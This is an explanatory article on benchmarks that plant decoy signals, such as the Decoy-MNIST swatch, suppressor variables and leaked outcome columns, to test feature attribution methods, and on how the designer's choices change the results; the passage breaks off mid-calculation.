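# Benchmarks that plant decoy signals to test attribution methods, and how far their results depend on the designer

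## How a planted signal tests an attribution method

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to it. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and their results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation).

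Ordinary data rarely show which of two conflicting attribution maps is right. Researchers therefore plant an artificial signal, called a decoy, whose role they know in advance, and check whether a method treats it correctly. A typical decoy is a small grey square in the corner of a picture, whose shade depends on the picture's class. If a model has learned to use the square, a good attribution method should highlight it. The test's designer also chooses how the square looks, how to configure each method and what counts as highlighting the square, and any of these choices can change the result.

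### Five ways to compute an attribution

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d. For an image classifier, f is normally the score of one class and the features are pixel values, scaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is white.

The simplest method is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A steep slope, whether positive or negative, means that a small change in the feature would change the output a lot, so people often rank features by the absolute value of the slope. But the slope only describes how the output behaves near x, so an important feature can have a slope near zero if the output has levelled off there. This problem is called gradient saturation.

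Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

IxGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

A black pixel has the value 0, so it always gets 0 here, however steep the slope.

Integrated gradients measures each feature against a baseline input x′, commonly a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

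IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline input to 1 at the real one. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline.

Occlusion covers a feature with a stand-in value and records how far the output falls:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

On images it usually covers a whole block of pixels at a time, since one pixel seldom matters much alone.

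Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and reference values fill in for the rest. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula has a plainer reading. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above 20 features. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation affordable. Its best-known general version, KernelSHAP, evaluates a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results.

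These methods can disagree even on a product of two features. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), covering either feature drops the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, which exceeds the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature ½. Sarpong and Commey show that if the baseline is (1, 0) instead, integrated gradients gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, although the model and the prediction are the same. They regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own baseline.

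### Why ordinary data give no right answer

Experts can't reliably test an attribution method by judging whether its heat maps look sensible, because the model may rely on a pattern that makes no sense to them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells the case of a model that had learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of readmission to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care. An attribution that gave asthma much of the credit for a low risk score would describe the model accurately, but a doctor would find it absurd, and an attribution that wrongly left asthma out would look more sensible.

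Reading the answer off the model's weights is no easier. Even the small network that Ross and colleagues used for images of digits has about 41,000 weights. A third option is to delete the features that a method ranks highest and see whether the output falls. But deletion, like occlusion, needs a replacement value, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the data. For instance, if two features are always equal in the data, blanking one creates a combination that never occurred in training.

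A decoy avoids much of this, because the designer controls how the added feature relates to the label. The attribution that the benchmark then counts as correct is its ground truth, often a mask that marks which pixels belong to the decoy. Decoys come in two kinds:

- A predictive decoy carries information about the label in training, so that a model can use it. If the model does use it, an attribution method ought to highlight it.
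- A non-predictive decoy carries no information about the label, so that a model has no reason to rely on it. A method that highlights it has, on the face of it, made a mistake.

The same grey square is predictive if its shade depends on the class and non-predictive if the designer draws the shade at random for every image.

A model may not use a signal even when it could. Ross and colleagues built two classes of colour images, each five pixels by five. In one class, the four corner pixels all matched and the three pixels in the top middle all differed, and in the other class neither was true. Either rule alone separates the classes perfectly, but the network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. The gradient highlighted the corners, as did LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs. A benchmark that used the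 top-middle pixels as its ground truth would have marked both methods wrong, even though they described the network correctly.

The word "decoy" also has an unrelated meaning in this literature. In *DANCE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), decoys are copies of an input, perturbed in ways that barely change the network's internal representation of it. The method computes an attribution for every copy and scores each feature by the gap between its highest and lowest attributions. These decoys are part of an attribution method and provide no ground truth for testing one.

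### Decoy-MNIST

The best-known planted signal of this kind is in Decoy-MNIST, also by Ross and colleagues. They added a 4 × 4 grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the swatch has the shade 255 − 25y, where y is the digit and shades run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A 0 therefore gets a white swatch, a 7 a dark grey one (80), and a 9 a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade is random.

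On ordinary MNIST, their network classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. On Decoy-MNIST, it classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images, which shows that it had come to depend on the swatch. It mistook a 7 for a 3 in one test image, where both LIME and the gradient put weight on the swatch. But the network must also have used the digit, because a network that looked only at the swatch would get about one test digit in ten right. A heat map that covers both swatch and digit may therefore be correct, even though a benchmark that scores it with a mask over the swatch would count part of it as an error.

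Ross and colleagues made Decoy-MNIST mainly to test a training method. Their method adds a penalty whenever the gradient is large inside a region that a person has marked as irrelevant, and marking the swatch restored the network's ordinary test accuracy. Much later work uses the dataset for the same purpose. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) compares training methods on it and on two new datasets built on its pattern, one from images of skin and one from film reviews. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses it in a similar comparison. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) instead test an attribution method in *H-Sets*. They wanted to show that their method, which groups pixels with the help of an image-segmentation model, would still find a meaningless patch if the classifier relied on one. Their evidence is a figure in which the method highlights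 the patch, and they give no score.

Results on Decoy-MNIST are hard to compare because the name now covers several datasets. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 72.5%. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues let the decoy fill half of the image, swapped its position with the digit's at random, and gave each test image the decoy of a different digit. Plain training then reached 15.1%, compared with 63.89% for Ghitu and colleagues. The networks also differ, so the decoys do not account for the whole spread.

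Heo and colleagues say they changed the dataset because all the training methods had done equally well on an earlier version, which left nothing to compare. On their version, the 2017 gradient penalty reached 72.5%, their own combined methods reached 96.9%, and a rival penalty called CDEP reached 14.5%, no better than plain training. They attribute the gap between CDEP's old and new results to the much larger decoy. These scores are for training methods, and wanting a harder test is reasonable, but scores that had been equal differed by more than 80 points after one team redrew the decoy.

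Planted signals can also reveal differences between attribution methods. Ross and colleagues joined a table of breast-tumour measurements to four measurements of iris flowers, matching them so that the flower measurements corresponded to the tumour's class. Average test accuracy was 92% with the flower columns and 81% without them, so the network was using them. The gradient was large on the flower columns, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even when the researchers changed how it perturbed the inputs. They acknowledge that a table of continuous values may be a pathological case for LIME, which works best when it can remove a few meaningful chunks. LIME did identify a different kind of decoy, the swatch in Decoy-MNIST.

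### A black patch and a white one

The colour of a patch can matter as much as the kind of data. Take a model with only two pixels, where p belongs to a planted patch and q lies elsewhere in the image. The model computes

f = 3(1 − p) + 0.2q

so a darker patch means a higher score. The designer has planted a black patch, and the input is p = 0, q = 1, which gives f = 3.2. Painting the patch white would bring the output down to 0.2. Turning q black would only bring it down to 3.0. The model plainly relies on the patch far more than on q.

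The gradient is −3 for p and 0.2 for q, so ranking by size puts the patch first. Integrated gradients from a black baseline input puts q first. The patch has the same value in the input and the baseline, so p gets (0 − 0) × (−3) = 0, while q gets (1 − 0) × 0.2 = 0.2. The model gives the all-black image a score of 3.0, and the attributions account exactly for the remaining 0.2. From a white baseline input, p gets (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3 and q gets (1 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.

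Suppose the designer had planted a white patch instead and the model had learned f = 3p + 0.2q, with p = 1 and q = 1. The output is 3.2 again, and flipping the patch to the opposite colour again costs 3 points. The attributions are now different:

| Method | Black patch: p, q | White patch: p, q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 3, 0.2 | 3, 0.2 |
| Input times gradient | 0, 0.2 | 3, 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline input | 0, 0.2 | 3, 0.2 |
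| Integrated gradients, white baseline input | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores as integrated gradients here if they use the same reference, because f is the sum of a term for p and a term for q.

When the patch is black, input times gradient and the black baseline input fail the benchmark, and the white baseline input passes. When the patch is white, these results reverse. The model depends on the patch equally in both cases, so the patch's colour alone decided which method failed. One could fairly object that the black baseline input was only meant to show how the image differs from a black one, not what the model relies on. But a benchmark that takes the patch as its ground truth will still record a failure, and readers will see the score without the objection.

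A grey baseline input helps in this example, where it gives p 1.5 and q 0.1 for either colour of patch. It would not solve the problem in Decoy-MNIST, where the swatches come in ten shades and any single baseline shade puts some digit's decoy at a disadvantage. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance between the swatch and the baseline input. With a black baseline, that distance is 1 for the swatch on a training image of a 0 and only 0.12 for the swatch on a 9. With a white baseline, the swatch on a 0 gets an attribution of zero. With a mid-grey baseline, the swatch on a 5 gets almost zero, because its shade of 130 is close to the middle of the scale.

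### The choices a designer makes

The patch's colour is one design choice among many, meaning something that another competent author could have decided differently. They arise in roughly this order:

1. Which features count as the right answer. A mask over the swatch in Decoy-MNIST leaves out the digit, which the network also used.
2. How to plant the signal and show that the model uses it. Ross and colleagues relied on a fall in test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues went further and reassigned the labels, so that the original content of the images no longer predicted them. The designer also sets how often the signal accompanies the label: *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured square to anything from none to 95% of the training images of dogs, and trains a new network for each share.
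3. How visible the signal is, and what to compare the result with. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) plants three different shortcuts in small pictures of clothing: a patch, a background and a colour cast. A cast tints the picture as a whole and leaves no small region for a heat map to single out. A bright square has the opposite problem, since even an edge detector that knows nothing of the model would find it. A detector of that kind can serve as a control, a comparison condition that shows what score arises without the thing under test.
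4. Which code and settings each method gets, including the baseline input. If everyone ran one reference implementation, this would at least stay constant from paper to paper.
5. How to score the result. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* keeps the top 10% of pixels and measures what proportion of them lies inside the patch. On Decoy-MNIST the same score could never exceed about 0.2, because the top tenth holds 78 pixels and the swatch has 16.
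6. How many seeds to run, a seed being the number that starts a random process such as training or sampling.
7. For a language model, which rule or behaviour to train into it. Text has no corner in which to put a grey square, and researchers often plant the signal in the model's behaviour instead. A model with a deliberately trained behaviour of this sort is a model organism.
8. How many versions of the decoy to build. A designer who had tried both a black patch and a white one would have seen the ranking of methods change.

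## Deciding which features count as the right answer

The designer of a decoy benchmark first has to decide what makes an attribution correct. Published benchmarks use three definitions:

- **Reliance**: a feature is a right answer if changing it changes the model's output.
- **Association**: a feature is a right answer if it carries information about the label in the data.
- **Cause**: a feature is a right answer if changing it in the world would change the outcome that the label records.

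Whether a heat map is right to highlight the swatch in a Decoy-MNIST test image depends on the definition. It is right under the reliance definition, since the fall in test accuracy showed that the network relied on the swatch. It is wrong under the causal definition, since repainting a swatch never changes which digit somebody wrote. Under the association definition, the answer depends on which set of images the designer has in mind, because the shade was associated with the digit in the training images but not in the test images.

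The strokes of the digit result from the writer's choice of digit, so they aren't causes either. Pixels are usually effects of whatever the label records, so the causal definition rarely suits image benchmarks. The definition matters more for tabular data about people.

### A useful feature with no link to the label

Reliance and association conflict most clearly for a suppressor, a feature that is not associated with the label but that a model still uses to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can interpret a reading better if it also has the patient's age.

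Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

y = z

Here z is a signal, d is a disturbance independent of z, and y is the label. The first feature records the signal and the disturbance together, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting one from the other recovers the label exactly:

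x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z = y

So the best model is f = x₁ − x₂. Suppose that z and d are each +1 or −1, with equal probability. There are then four equally common cases:

| z | d | x₁ | x₂ | Label y | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A model given only x₁ can get 75% of cases right, because it has to guess whenever x₁ is 0. A model given only x₂ can do no better than chance, while one given both is always right.

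When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the output is 1, which is correct. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), input times gradient, and occlusion with a replacement value of 0 all assign 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. They therefore give all the credit for a correct prediction to x₂, which has no association with the label.

That attribution is right if features should get credit when the model relies on them, because changing x₂ from −1 to 1 while x₁ stays at 0 flips the output from 1 to −1. It is wrong if features must be associated with y to get credit, because x₂ is independent of y. If the standard is causation, neither x₁ nor x₂ should get any credit, because both are readings, and altering a reading would not alter the signal.

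Counting only the top-ranked features does not remove the conflict. If the second feature were a third of the disturbance, x₂ = d/3, the best model would be x₁ − 3x₂, and the suppressor x₂ would have the larger weight.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many methods on a version of this problem with correlated Gaussian noise. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and several others all gave the suppressor non-zero importance. The few methods that gave it zero all use statistics of the training data. One of these, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the table above. Deletion tests give higher scores to the methods that assign the suppressor importance, because without x₂ the model does no better than chance in half the cases.

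Reliance is also ambiguous here. If the disturbance itself changed, x₁ and x₂ would move together and the output would stay the same. The model therefore relies on the reading x₂, but its output does not depend on what x₂ measures. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. A designer can answer them by defining reliance as the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, but must then state that definition in the benchmark.

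### XAI-TRIS: association as the ground truth

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a set of image benchmarks around association. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, against a noisy background. A model has to sort the images into two classes, in four different tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T shape near the top left and the other has an L shape near the bottom right. The shape's values add to the background's.
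- In the multiplicative task, the shapes and places are the same, but the shape scales the background's values instead of adding to them.
- In the translation and rotation task, a single T or L can appear anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and each shape either raises or lowers the values of the pixels under it. In one class both shapes do the same, and in the other they do opposite things.

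Clark and colleagues combined each task with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar values, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise on the shape itself. A model can use the outside pixel to subtract that noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor. Accuracy on the linear task, the only one that suits a linear model, fits this account. A single-layer model reached 89.7% with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, although the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images.

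The ground truth is a mask over the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers both positions where a shape can appear, including the empty one, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Another designer could reasonably have counted only the visible shape, and a method that highlighted the empty position would then have scored lower.

The XOR task does not fit the definition neatly. A pixel in the T is raised in half the images of each class and lowered in the other half, so it carries information about the label only in combination with the other shape. Clark and colleagues therefore also accept a feature whose link to the label exists "by construction". But if the benchmark counted every feature that is informative in combination, it would have to count suppressors too, such as x₂ in the two-feature example, which determines the label whenever x₁ is 0.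 The XOR shapes differ from a suppressor only in that the designer chose the shapes to fit the label and drew the noise without regard to it. So someone who had only the data, and did not know how it was generated, could not always reconstruct the mask.

Clark and colleagues ran sixteen attribution methods on the single-layer model, a fully connected network, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They also scored four controls that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random scores, and the image itself used as the heat map. Popular methods often did not score significantly better than the random scores or the edge detectors, and they gave importance to pixels with no statistical relationship to the label. Haufe and colleagues cite a separate controlled study in which methods favoured conspicuous image features, even ones absent from training.

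The heat maps also differed greatly between architectures, even though Clark and colleagues compared them only on images that all the relevant models had classified correctly. If association defines the right answer, each image has one right answer whatever the architecture, so at least some of those maps must be wrong. If reliance defines it, all the maps could be right, because two networks can reach the same class from different pixels. Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of a shape's pixels, which they say "must be considered equally correct", and they include a score that does not penalise omissions. But they make no similar allowance for a model that uses pixels outside the shape.

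### Should a benchmark penalise a true description of the model?

The case for association starts from the fact that people often assume a highlighted feature is statistically related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes this relation from influence on the model, and argues that a feature should need the relation to count as important. A doctor may reject a sound model after seeing that it gives weight to age when predicting a disease unrelated to age. A scientist looking for genes linked to a disease may spend years on one that the model uses only to correct a measurement.

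Haufe and colleagues also describe a regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from another feature so that the model's output no longer varies with the attribute. A method that reports only the weight cannot distinguish between these two uses.

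The objection is that a benchmark based on association penalizes methods for describing the model accurately. The model x₁ − x₂ has weights 1 and −1. The gradient equals these weights, but the benchmark counts the weight on x₂ as a false positive. Association can also be measured without a model, so in the two-feature example someone could get a perfect score by correlating each feature with the label. The right answer would still be x₁ even if training had gone wrong and produced a network that used only x₂.

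Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods mostly aim to find the features a model uses, but argue that this information is not enough for people's purposes. They present association as a necessary condition for those purposes, not a complete definition of a correct explanation. They also accept that different users need different definitions. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which ones the model relies on, because dropping a suppressor would reduce accuracy.

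That reply justifies using association, but it also limits what a low score on XAI-TRIS can prove. A low score shows that a heat map is a poor guide to which pixels are associated with the label. It does not show that the map misdescribes the network, because with a smoothed background the network can use pixels outside the mask to cancel noise inside it. With independent noise, those pixels cannot help in this way, so a low score is stronger evidence against the map, unless the network has learned chance patterns in its training images.

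### A leaked outcome in a marketing trial

Even a strong association does not tell someone what to change. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, therefore define the right answer for feature i as its effect on the outcome Y:

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

E is an average, and "do" means that someone sets the feature to that value rather than observing it. The values +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean. FADO is a neural network trained on synthetic tables with known effects. For every column of a new table, it estimates this quantity divided by the standard deviation of Y.

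One of its tests uses a trial in which a retailer e-mailed men's clothing offers to randomly chosen customers, sent nothing to others, and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added five columns to the data on 42,613 customers: a slightly noisy copy of the outcome, a column correlated with receiving the e-mail, and three columns of pure noise. They then trained a classifier based on decision trees to predict visits and ran SHAP on it.

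The classifier reached an AUC of 0.998, so it would almost always rank a random visitor above a random non-visitor. Flaxman and colleagues attribute this entirely to the leaked copy. SHAP ranked the leaked column first with a score of 3.67, and the next column scored 0.13. That ranking describes the classifier correctly. But editing the leaked column would not send anyone to the website, so its true effect is 0, and the ranking is wrong if the right answer is defined by causal effect. As Flaxman and colleagues note, SHAP is meant to explain predictions, so this result is not a malfunction.

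FADO did no better on the leak, estimating an effect of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.32). DR-Learner, an established method for estimating treatment effects, gave 1.08. In the trial, the e-mail itself had an effect of 0.22, but FADO estimated −0.01. So although FADO was designed for the causal target, in this test it assigned a large effect to the decoy and almost none to the real cause. It did much better on simulated data.

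A causal ground truth can be unfair to the methods under test. Flaxman and colleagues show that "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can produce data with exactly the same distribution, in which case no method that uses only the data can be right about both. The designer knows which is true from having built the column, but it may be impossible to determine from the data the method is given.

The causal definition can also fault a method for leaving something out. In another of their examples, X₁ affects X₂, which in turn affects Y. A model that sees X₂ gains almost nothing from X₁, so SHAP gives X₁ little importance. Yet changing X₁ would change the outcome. For each of the features below, at least one of the three definitions disagrees with the others:

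| Feature | Model relies on it | Association with the label | Cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor x₂ | Yes | No | No |
| Leaked copy of the outcome | Yes | Yes | No |
| X₁, which acts only through X₂ | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Swatch, Decoy-MNIST training images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swatch, Decoy-MNIST test images | Yes | No | No |

### Setting the weights by hand

A designer who controls how the data are generated can work out the associations and causes in advance. It is harder to predict which features the network will rely on, because that also depends on what it learns. Ross and colleagues' network used the corner rule and ignored an equally good one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report a similar failure in *AttributionLab*. Their images had relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, but the network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects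 at the edge.

Their solution is to skip training and set the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. Each image contains patches in several colours on a background that never changes. For every foreground colour, the network has a detector that checks a pixel's red, green and blue values (r, g, b) against the target values (R, G, B):

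C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each I is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The three terms add up to 3 only when all of them match, so C is 1 for the right colour and 0 for any other. Later layers count the matching pixels to get that colour's score. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so pixels of one colour raise its probability and lower the others. The designers therefore know which pixels count for or against each class, and that pixels of the same colour matter equally.

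Zhang and colleagues required a method to score at least 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels that the attribution covers. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when they scored only the pixels that count for a class, and also when they scored only those that count against it. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline input and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. None of these failures can be blamed on the network having learned something unexpected, because its designers built it to behave exactly as it does instead of training it.

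The result for the black baseline input still depends on how Zhang and colleagues define relevance. They judge a pixel by what happens when it is added to the background or removed, which makes the background colour the natural reference. Integrated gradients from black measures a different property of the same network, and knowing every weight does not determine which property a benchmark should use.

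The replacement value matters for deletion tests too. Zhang and colleagues added units to the network that respond erratically to any unfamiliar colour, to imitate a trained network that meets unusual input. They used the known right answer to check how well three common tests ranked attribution methods. One of these tests, insertion, adds pixels in order of importance and tracks how the output changes. With the erratic units present, its rank correlation with the true order fell from 0.42 to 0.02, while deletion's fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

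The price of this certainty is realism. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which is comparable to a small trained network, but it works unlike one. A pixel whose red value is off by a single step out of 255 does not match at all, whereas a trained network would normally respond to similar colours in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully resemble a trained network. They tested only image tasks, with convolutional and fully connected layers, and left out transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. (Other researchers have applied the same idea there by building language models with known circuits.)

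They therefore treat the benchmark as a sanity check. If a method fails, it does not work for every network of the kind in question, but passing is little evidence that it works on trained networks. For someone who only explains trained networks, even a failure may matter less than it seems if it comes from a feature that those networks lack, such as the exact colour match.

### Writing the definition down

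Haufe and colleagues recommend that researchers find out what the users of an explanation need to know before formally defining it. A developer removing unused inputs needs to know which features the model relies on, while a retailer deciding whether to send an e-mail needs to know which features cause the outcome. The regulator with the hiring model needs to know about both reliance and association, because neither alone shows whether the model exploits the protected attribute.

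Naming the definition is not enough, since each one leaves something open:

- For reliance, the designer should say what value replaces the feature and whether the other features stay fixed.
- For association, the designer should say whether a feature must be informative on its own or may be informative in combination, and whether this refers to the training or the test data.
- For cause, the designer should name the outcome and the intervention, and say whether the methods under test receive enough information to work out the effect.

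The designer should also say how the benchmark treats features that the model may use but the mask leaves out. On Decoy-MNIST, for example, the swatch could count as correct because repainting only the swatch in another shade used in training changes the network's output. The digit's strokes could count as neither right nor wrong, because the network uses them too. Before counting every remaining pixel as wrong, the designer would first have to check that the network ignores the three black corners, since they help to show where the swatch is.

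## Planting a signal and showing that the model uses it

A designer who chooses the reliance definition has to show that the network relies on the decoy, even if the decoy perfectly matches the label. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues published a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always indicated which animal was shown, and they counted only the background as the right answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) reports that a network trained on that dataset reached high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both together, so a method that highlighted the animal could have been right.

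Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by spoiling the old signal before they plant a new one. Suppose that the task is to detect cancer in X-rays and the decoy is a watermark:

1. Weaken the natural link between image and label. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that sees only the original content can then expect to get at most max(r, 1 − r) of the new labels right. At r = 0.5 the labels are coin flips and the limit is 50%.
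2. Insert the decoy according to the new label, for example by adding the watermark to every positive image and leaving the negative ones alone.
3. Train a network on the modified images and the new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on modified test images. If the accuracy is well above the limit from step 1, the network must be using the watermark.
5. Add the watermark to test images and remove it again, and check that the output follows it.

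A model that ignores the decoy can also score above the limit by luck, and a binomial formula gives the probability. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, each test set had 200 images. The probability of getting at least 190 right without using the decoy is about 10⁻⁴⁴ with r = 0.5, about one in a billion with r = 0.8, and about 1 in 120 with r = 0.9. With r = 1 the limit is 100%, so accuracy can't show whether the model uses the decoy.

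Deletion tests have to replace whatever they delete with some other value. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic data. Step 5 also avoids it, because the designer still has the image without the decoy. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used the original images to check heat maps. They restored the original pixels wherever a map had located the decoy and recorded how often the network returned to the correct class.

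Random labels also destroy the original task, so the network has no real evidence to combine with the shortcut, whereas most deployed models have to combine the two. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the task in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They expanded collections of film reviews and online comments by 20%, adding examples in which made-up words determined the label. In the simplest version, one made-up word meant class 0 and another meant class 1. In a harder version, both words appeared and their order determined the class. Bastings and colleagues also put single made-up words into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a word's presence alone did not reveal the label.

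They then tested the networks on new examples that all contained the shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7%. Networks trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, so the rest of the text did not reveal the label. On the original test data, learning the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) similarly compares a normal network with one that has learned a planted tag in medical images.

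### What high accuracy leaves open

High accuracy at r = 0.5 shows that the network gets its information about the label from the region where the decoy can appear, but not which pixels in that region it uses. A network might use only the top row of a 20 × 20 square, while the mask covers all 400 pixels. A perfect heat map would then highlight only those 20 pixels. It would score 100% if the benchmark measured how much of the attribution falls inside the mask, but 5% if it measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the mask.

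Lin and colleagues show an example where restoring the original image under only part of a planted square corrected the network's error. A designer can look for the parts that matter by repainting one strip of the decoy at a time. But if either of two edges is enough for the network, repainting one will change nothing, and both will seem useless. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to deletion tests. To avoid this problem, the designer would have to repaint strips in combination as well.

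Recent benchmarks still treat the whole decoy as the right answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and assumes that the network's decision depends on the region the shape covers. The background does not predict the class, so it is reasonable to count attribution to it as an error. But a network could tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner, and the benchmark would still treat the whole triangle as the correct region.

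Accuracy also says little about features outside the decoy that sway the output without changing the predicted class. Suppose that m is +1 when the watermark is present and −1 when it is absent, q is an irrelevant feature that is also +1 or −1, and the network computes

f = 10m + 3q

The model predicts the positive class whenever f is above 0. The sign of f always matches m, so accuracy is 100%. But q also affects the output, so the gradient correctly gives m only 10/13 (77%) of the total attribution. Zhou and colleagues expect nearly 100% of the attribution to fall on the decoy when accuracy is above 95%, and argue that other features can account for at most the remaining 5% of errors. High accuracy limits the errors that q can cause, but not its effect on the output.

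As in XAI-TRIS, the mask must also cover places where the decoy could have appeared but did not. Zhou and colleagues use the term "joint effective region" for all the pixels that any version of the decoy could have changed.

### Five artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues first applied their procedure to photographs of easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They collected 1,200 images per species and trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, from scratch. The decoy was one of five artefacts that might get into a dataset by accident:

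- blurring towards the edges of the picture
- dimming in the centre
- a shift of colour in a stripe
- random pixels in a stripe
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits, placed at random inside a rectangle

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, each on a random pair of species and a random artefact, and added the artefact only to positive images. They scored only the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. The score was the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the joint effective region.

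The five methods tested were the gradient, LIME, a gradient-based version of SHAP, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. None consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%. Part of the missing 31% could be genuine reliance on other pixels, as in the example with q, but the score can't separate that from error.

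SHAP's results depended heavily on the type of artefact, and it did best on the watermark. Its score for the watermark rose with test accuracy as training progressed. For other combinations of method and artefact, the rise was slight or erratic, although those networks must also have been relying increasingly on the artefact. SHAP's score for the watermark also rose as the font size increased from 7 to 15 pixels. This is a drawback, because people most need help with artefacts they would otherwise miss.

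Attribution methods often identified the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the negative class by default when there is none. They add that perturbation methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one.

They also varied r from 0.5 to 1 in 120 further runs. Above 0.5 the network can use both the artefact and the bird, so no single split of the attribution is correct. As a yardstick, they calculated Shapley values with accuracy as the payoff. Take a perfect network, which scores 0.5 with no information, r with only the bird, and 1 with the artefact, whether or not it also has the bird. Averaging over the two orders in which the artefact and the bird can arrive gives

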